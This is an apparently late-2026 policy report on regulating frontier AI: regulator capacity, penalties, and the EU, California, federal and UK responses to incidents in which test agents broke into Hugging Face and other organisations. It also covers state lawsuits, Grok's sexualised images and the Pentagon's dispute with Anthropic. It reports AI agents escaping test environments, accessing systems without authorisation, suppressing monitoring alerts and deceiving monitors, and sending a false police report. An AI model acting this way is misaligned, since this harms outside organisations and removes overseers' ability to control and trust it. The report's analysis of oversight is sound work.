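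Publicity and later lawsuits matter most where the official penalty is small. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may avoid one that a court found had lied about safety. If a model later contributes to a disaster, the victims' lawyers could use that ruling to argue that the company knew its safeguards were poor, and damages for 50 deaths could be far larger than $1 million. These costs are hard to predict, so a cautious company may give them far more weight than a reckless one.

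The calculation also treats the whole $20 million as a loss. A developer that would run most of the tests anyway, because they help it find faults in its product, may spend only a few million dollars more to comply. Many companies also obey laws without doing this arithmetic, since their lawyers and directors do not want to approve a plan to break one. California's law can therefore influence responsible companies despite its small penalties, but it gives the state little power over a company that has decided to ignore it.

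### The officials and their budgets

A company pays a fine only if officials notice the violation, can prove it and decide to pursue it. If they notice one violation in ten, can prove half of those, and impose fines in half of the cases they can prove, a violation has a 2.5% chance of leading to a fine. At that chance, spending $20 million on tests is justified if the company expects the maximum EU fine, but far from justified if it expects a tenth of the maximum. More staff could raise all three chances.

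The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures when a member of the European Parliament asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If tens of models pass the EU's compute threshold, as some expected in April 2026, the unit will have only one or two people per model.

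Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced. He cites a report by the European think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the current safety unit. The team that enforces the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on the Commission's long experience with competition cases. The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would add to the AI Office's work by having it supervise AI products whose maker developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms.

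The office can get outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports it, and according to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic has offered that agency access to Mythos. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with evaluating dangerous abilities. That might pay for good tests of several models, but it is only about half of what the developer in the example would spend on one testing programme.

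Pay is a harder problem. The Commission hired many of the AI Office's first technical specialists on contracts that start at roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month before allowances. UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service. Most American federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards alone at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of around 4,000. Governments can attract some experts with the importance of the work and the chance to examine every company's models, but they will struggle to keep those who most want high pay.

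UK AISI is the best equipped of the testing bodies, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. CAISI has had much less. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 budget, and Meta alone spent more than twice that on federal lobbying the following year. Britain has no frontier law for UK AISI to help enforce, however, and California, which does have one, lacks a comparable testing team.

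SB 53 relies on agencies that already had other duties. The Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires, and the Attorney General's lawyers handle everything from consumer fraud to civil rights. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 does not charge developers for the cost of oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California must therefore pay for AI specialists from the same budget that funds firefighters and prosecutors.

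*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The report also says California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors' careers illustrate the competition for experts. By the time the report appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had joined the Office of Emergency Services, another had gone to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI.

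New York and Illinois have a better way to fund enforcement, which is to charge large developers for it. If New York's office employed 20 people at $200,000 each and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $800,000 a year, a small amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The Illinois agency can also bill developers for any deficit from earlier years, and penalties go into a fund that the Attorney General controls. Because the fees are compulsory, an office can criticise a developer without risking its funding, whereas UK AISI might lose its early access to models if it did so.

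A small regulator can also choose methods that need fewer people. Christoph suggests that the AI Office ask every signatory of the code of practice to show how it keeps its commitments. Officials could compare the answers and concentrate on the weakest. Companies would have to put their claims in writing and could be fined for misleading ones. This would be a better use of 40 people than waiting for an accident, although somebody would still need the technical skill to recognise a false answer.

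### Penalties and lawsuits so far

The European Commission had not fined a frontier developer under the AI Act by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power to do so, though it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. New York and Illinois cannot penalise anyone under their frontier AI laws until January 2027.

California has gone further and opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in August 2026 after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

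In mid-November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive.

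Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53 and doesn't depend on it. The accusation of deception is closer to SB 53, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General's summary of the suit doesn't mention that law. Prosecutors have good reason to prefer older laws, because SB 53 would cap fines at $1 million per violation and require them to connect the false statement to a catastrophic risk or to the company's safety framework.

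Bonta's office sued about three months after opening a formal investigation, and did so without a specialised AI regulator. But the incident was already public, so the office knew what to investigate. A company that quietly skipped a test would be much harder to catch.

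## How governments responded when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face and three other organisations. By December 6, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, California had sued OpenAI, and the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from both companies. The European Commission had sent both companies questions but had not opened a formal investigation. California officials concluded that the state's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its incident.

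### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents of their own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic's incident involved three other organisations.

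Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The delay matters because every reporting law depends on the developer knowing what its models have done.

The July announcement also turned out to be incomplete. On September 30, OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The notices covered cases where its models had bypassed security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website. By then the public also knew of unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

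OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, review the Hugging Face incident. It later fired three safety employees, including its contact for the two groups, for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. SB 53 would probably not have protected the employees, because it does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

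### The European Commission's questions

The Commission could not yet fine anyone when OpenAI made its announcement, because its enforcement powers over frontier developers began 12 days later, on August 2. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

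Reports differ on when the Commission first used those powers. Some place the first requests for information in August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), dated September 9, reports that the Commission sent them that week. Other reports mention requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The most likely explanation is that there were two rounds of requests.

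The earlier round was general. It went to selected developers of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name, and asked about these subjects:

- how they protect models and infrastructure, including against theft of a model by people or by other AI systems;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

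The Commission separately asked more than 30 AI companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, said the Commission left some developers out of its safety requests because officials had already been in close dialogue with them.

The later round concerned the break-ins. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises an October 14 Euronews report. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The question about EU organisations does not appear in accounts of the earlier round.

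Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that on October 9 and October 14 Virkkunen listed security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, the same subjects as the earlier round, and named no companies. The Commission may therefore have sent only one set of safety requests, and journalists may have learned in October who had received it. The specific question about European victims makes two rounds more likely, but the Commission has not published any of the requests.

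The October 9 remarks opened the Scientific Panel's special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. According to the European Commission, the agenda also included recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Euronews reported that the experts said leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. They also feared that many incidents go unreported. These warnings were not a formal qualified alert.

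On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. As of December 6, it had not opened either. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies".

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The legal dispute is about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exemption is meant to let companies experiment without meeting every duty that applies to a finished product.

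The argument for the companies is that the Act did not apply, because the agents were still being tested and the models were not yet on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped. The Act's definitions support him, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which does not cover losing control of it.

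An unnamed Commission official read the Act more broadly, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good reason to have a rule, but weak support for the official's reading of the existing one. The exemption depends on whether the model was already on the market, whereas the official's test depends on where the damage occurred. The same article does say that "testing in real world conditions" is not exempt, and an agent that enters a real company's servers has plainly left the simulation. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system, outside a laboratory, to gather data about its intended purpose, and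 an accident does not fit that definition well.

The Commission has a better argument if it looks at the models with systemic risk that both companies already have on the EU market. Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. If a company did not foresee that an agent might leave a test environment, or failed to notice when one did, officials can reasonably ask whether it assessed the same danger in its products, which also act as agents. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

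This argument needs more evidence, because a badly guarded test of one model doesn't prove that the company neglected the risks of another model it had released months earlier. The Commission would have to find a link, such as a monitoring system that both models shared or an earlier model report that overlooked the danger. That is probably why it asked for documents before opening a case. Soares writes that two OpenAI models powered the agent that entered Hugging Face. If either was already on sale in the EU, the case may be simpler, because the exemption would not cover tests of that model.

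The Commission's power to fine developers began on August 2, after the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish its conduct in July. The Commission could answer that any weakness in the company's risk assessment continued after August 2, and base a fine on that later period.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that deadline covers a model under test, the AI Office should have received OpenAI's first report by July 26. The office does not routinely publish such reports.

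If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission can still ask them about the models they sell and fine them for false answers. But a developer could then keep an unreleased model in a poorly secured test environment for months without breaching the Act, and the harm in 2026 came from unreleased models. Only amending the exemption would fully close this gap.

### California's law and its lawsuit

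SB 53 was in force when the break-ins happened. If its 15-day reporting deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by August 5 at the latest. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Nobody was hurt when an agent entered Hugging Face's systems, so deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that might fit. A prosecutor would have to show that the model deceived OpenAI as well as breaking into another company, and that this made a disaster more likely.

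The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, is less certain than Snow was. It considers the answer "far from clear" under California's law and under the similar New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force.

OpenAI may have sent the state a report anyway, but the public can't check because such reports are confidential (CalMatters, 2025). Snow's statement shows that the state did not think OpenAI was required to send one. The public learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators.

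Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. It would have fit these events better than SB 53, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk of critical harm had increased.

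In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. The request is welcome evidence that the company sees a gap in the law. But OpenAI gave up little by asking, because it had already disclosed its own incident and a stricter rule would also bind its competitors.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI on November 16 without waiting for an amendment. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Giving up those profits could cost OpenAI far more than the maximum penalty under SB 53.

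The complaint says that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". It cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. This allegation appears to conflict with the state's view in August that there was nothing to report, since such deception can be reportable under SB 53. However, the complaint covers more than the Hugging Face break-in, and Snow spoke three months before Bonta filed it.

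OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. Its complaint of unequal treatment has some merit, because Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations and California has not sued it. But OpenAI notified 100 outside organisations, which is a good reason for the state to start with OpenAI. Regulators should still avoid leaving the companies that disclose most worse off than those that disclose little.

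### Federal officials and other states

Attorneys general from fifteen states acted before any federal agency did. On August 3, 13 days after the disclosure, they wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The letter did not legally compel an answer. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, which does compel an answer and which the state could issue without a frontier AI law.

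The federal government took two different approaches. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the accord on "Super Intelligence", which relies on the companies to police themselves. The next day, news broke that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for evidence. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also requested marketing materials and privacy policies, which makes sense because it is looking for violations of consumer protection law. A misleading promise that a product is safe could harm consumers, while a break-in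 at another company does not obviously harm them.

Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a company about to sell shares has strong reasons to settle questions about its safety quickly.

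### Britain's options

Without a frontier AI law, Britain had few options. UK AISI could ask OpenAI and Anthropic for an explanation through its voluntary agreements with them, and the Information Commissioner could investigate if the agents had exposed personal data in Britain.

UK AISI was also dealing with the unauthorised actions that models from the same two companies had taken during its own tests in July. A future British law might require the institute to report such incidents as well as receive reports of them.

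### The responses compared

| | European Union | California | US federal government | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law used | AI Act | Public nuisance and other older laws | Consumer protection law | No frontier AI law available |
| Companies questioned | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Only by agreement |
| Furthest step by December 6 | Formal requests for information | Lawsuit | Demands for documents and testimony | No step possible under a frontier law |
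| Main obstacle | Research exemption | SB 53 did not require a report | Must show harm to consumers or deception | UK AISI has no legal powers |

The official steps came in the following order, with intervals counted from OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. Anthropic disclosed its incidents slightly later, so its intervals are a few days shorter.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
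| August 2 | EU enforcement powers begin | 12 |
| August 3 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 13 |
| August 10 | California official says the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold | 20 |
| August 24 | Alabama issues a subpoena | 34 |
| By September 9 | European Commission sends its first, general requests | 50 at most |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | 70 |
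| September 30 | News of the FTC investigation | 71 |
| About October 1 | California announces its subpoena | 72 |
| October 9 | Scientific Panel meets | 80 |
| By October 14 | Commission requests information about the incidents | 72 to 85 |
| October 14 | FTC demands documents | 85 |
| October 26 | FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | 97 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 118 |
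| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that EU investigations are near | 136 |

The Commission was not unusually slow. If it sent its requests about the incidents between October 1 and 14, it did so 60 to 73 days after gaining its powers. The FTC, whose powers are much older, demanded documents 85 days after the disclosure. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office's new enforcement work, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

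Alabama acted faster because a subpoena required only a suspicion and a recipient, while the European Commission had to consider whether the AI Act applied. If the Commission opens its investigations in January, 164 to 194 days will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies released new models in November, before the Commission had finished assessing their answers about the summer's incidents.

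## Pressure through older laws, lawsuits and government contracts

Governments also put pressure on frontier developers through laws written for other purposes. Florida and eight other states sued OpenAI in 2026 under consumer protection law, and European and British regulators used online safety law against X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of real people. The Pentagon instead used its power as a customer to press for fewer restrictions, excluding Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

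### The states' suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts against the company, most of which also name its chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters, and that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. State prosecutors have separately opened a criminal investigation into conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

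In part of its civil case, Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, and Altman of releasing GPT-4o without sufficient review. Under Florida law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The state can therefore challenge a false statement about testing without proving that a better test would have found a particular danger.

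Florida is asking a court to stop OpenAI's alleged practices, including failing to warn users of risks, and to award damages. It also seeks up to $10,000 for each violation that the company knew or should have known was unfair or deceptive. If the court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled users, the maximum would be $1 billion, a thousand times the top penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. But the court could count far fewer violations or set a much lower amount for each.

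On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes, and they sued even though their party's administration opposes state AI laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

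The eight states also cite the summer's break-ins in their cases. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm from rogue agents and that it misled people about its safety tests.

The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask for limits on the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a judge agreed, OpenAI would need something like government approval to develop these models freely, which no American statute requires. A state court is poorly placed to run an approval process, because it has no testing staff and researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

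OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It offered to work with states on policies for the whole industry. OpenAI has a fair point about the remedy, since an order against it would not bind a rival with a worse chatbot, but it did not address the accusation that it misled its own users.

In August, between Florida's suit and the October ones, OpenAI had already introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on suicide and sexual conversations. All the incidents in the eight states' suits may date from before that change. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

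OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits, so the August version can't be credited to Florida's suit alone. But states have recently won changes through lawsuits. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement came almost three years after dozens of those states sued in 2023.

### Private injury suits

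Individuals and families can sue a developer for their own losses without waiting for an attorney general to act. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* describes private suits over delusions, suicides and a murder-suicide. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in past cases.

The best-known suit came in August 2025 from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day they sued and introduced them 34 days later. OpenAI acted quickly, but adding parental controls is much easier than fixing a model that deceives its monitors.

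The rules differ between states, but a plaintiff usually relies on one or more of these claims:

- Negligence: the company owed the plaintiff a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable injury.
- Defective design: the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and the defect caused the injury. Plaintiffs often also have to show that the company could have used a safer design.
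- Failure to warn: the company knew or should have known about a danger, gave no adequate warning, and so caused the injury.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. If a man kills himself after ChatGPT encouraged him to, OpenAI can argue that he was already ill or would have done it anyway. Many product liability claims also depend on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. She and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

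A lawsuit can pressure a company long before a verdict by exposing its records. Florida's complaint quotes notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about turning the nonprofit into a business. Those notes became public through Elon Musk's separate suit against OpenAI.

Damages do little to limit the largest risks, however, because a developer may be unable to pay them. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

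### Suits over unsafe testing

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in concerns what the company does before it releases a model. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of deliberately omitting or removing safeguards from experimental models, and of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The break-in lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI told the state that it has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

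The subpoena was useful because it revealed that number, which the public did not know before. But the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of every incident. A state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but this takes time. The European Commission can instead fine a developer for an incomplete answer.

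California relies on two old laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the judge instead counted each customer OpenAI misled, the maximum for 400,000 customers would also be $1 billion.

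The other law covers public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as health or safety. A judge can order a company to remove a nuisance that still threatens people, so California does not have to wait for a second attack. Courts disagree about how far this old doctrine extends to modern industries. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson. California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017, they upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint.

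Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and Irreplaceable Education Fund, filed a broader suit in San Francisco around November 12. They accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of developing systems that the companies cannot reliably control. Their examples include an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are seeking a court order but no money.

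Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice. The nonprofits will probably need a similar argument, because most of the harm they fear has not happened.

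### Grok's images and online safety law

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared nearly naked. Musk's xAI owned both X and Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

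Regulators responded within weeks, and X changed Grok before any of them had reached a decision:

| Date in 2026 | Regulator or government | X |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Ofcom, the British regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by January 9 | |
| January 8 | European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
| January 9 | | Limits image generation on X to paying users |
| January 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
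| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| January 14 | California opens an investigation | Says it has stopped Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| January 26 | European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

Arizona also opened an investigation, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*. So many governments acted at once that nobody can say which of them led X to act. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia took effect immediately, so they may have mattered as much as the threat of British or European fines.

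The changes were also incomplete. X's first response left the feature available to anyone who paid. After the second, Reuters reporters found that Grok still often produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters said those people had not consented.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X made this assessment for Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act similarly requires a service to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change.

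Both laws require a kind of safety practice before anyone is hurt. But they apply to the service that carries the content, and they covered Grok largely because it was part of X. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate app and website, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Ministers promised that month to extend the act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

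Regulators can deal with illegal images more easily than with catastrophic risk for practical reasons too. Anyone could see the pictures on X, criminal law already covered many of them, and the company could switch off the feature that made them. A model's ability to help design a biological weapon appears only in specialised tests or private conversations. It may be inseparable from abilities that researchers use to develop vaccines, and there is no illegal content to remove until someone misuses it.

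### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, which would prevent suppliers from forbidding any use the law allows.

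On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used in 2023 to demand safety reports. The act lets the government make a company fill government orders before those of other customers. It is less clear whether officials can use it to make a company supply a different product, such as a model without its usual restrictions, and Hegseth never tested this in court.

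Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which provide the computing that Anthropic needs to operate.

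The formal orders were narrower. They barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon but did not cut Anthropic off from its computing suppliers. Hegseth signed a determination on March 3, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

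The Pentagon's main argument is that commanders who depend on a model need to know it will work during an operation, and that a supplier that can forbid a use can also withdraw its help at the worst moment. Many people would add that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools.

Amodei argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also warned that AI can combine scattered pieces of information that the government may legally obtain into a detailed picture of a person's life. On that view, "lawful" is too weak a limit because surveillance laws predate this capability. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions when it signed the contract, and could have bought from another company when it came to dislike them.

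Anthropic said in February that its two restrictions had not affected any government mission. Judges later found that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Both can be true because Claude has many other built-in limits, but the finding makes the Pentagon's worry more credible than it seemed from Anthropic's statement.

The government also undermined its own case. Within one week it threatened to compel Anthropic's help as essential to national defence, then declared the company a danger to national security. A day after the designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract that it described as excluding autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Endrias and Rozenshtein caution that OpenAI's published terms may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because they refer to laws and policies that the government can change.

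### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon used two procurement statutes, which Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier public use of either, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The statutes differ in ways that affected the lawsuits:

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement law) | Section 4713 (supply chain act of 2018) |
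|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company | Not required | Required, but can come later in an urgent case |
| Where a company can sue | The statute limits court review; Anthropic sued in a federal trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won in August 2026 | Lost on September 25, 2026 |

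In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March, along with Trump's order to the other agencies. Her final ruling in August found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its software.

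The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 act requires an agency to find that exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for that finding. He cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude and a dispute over whether its contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation then under way.

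Katsas also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. In his view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

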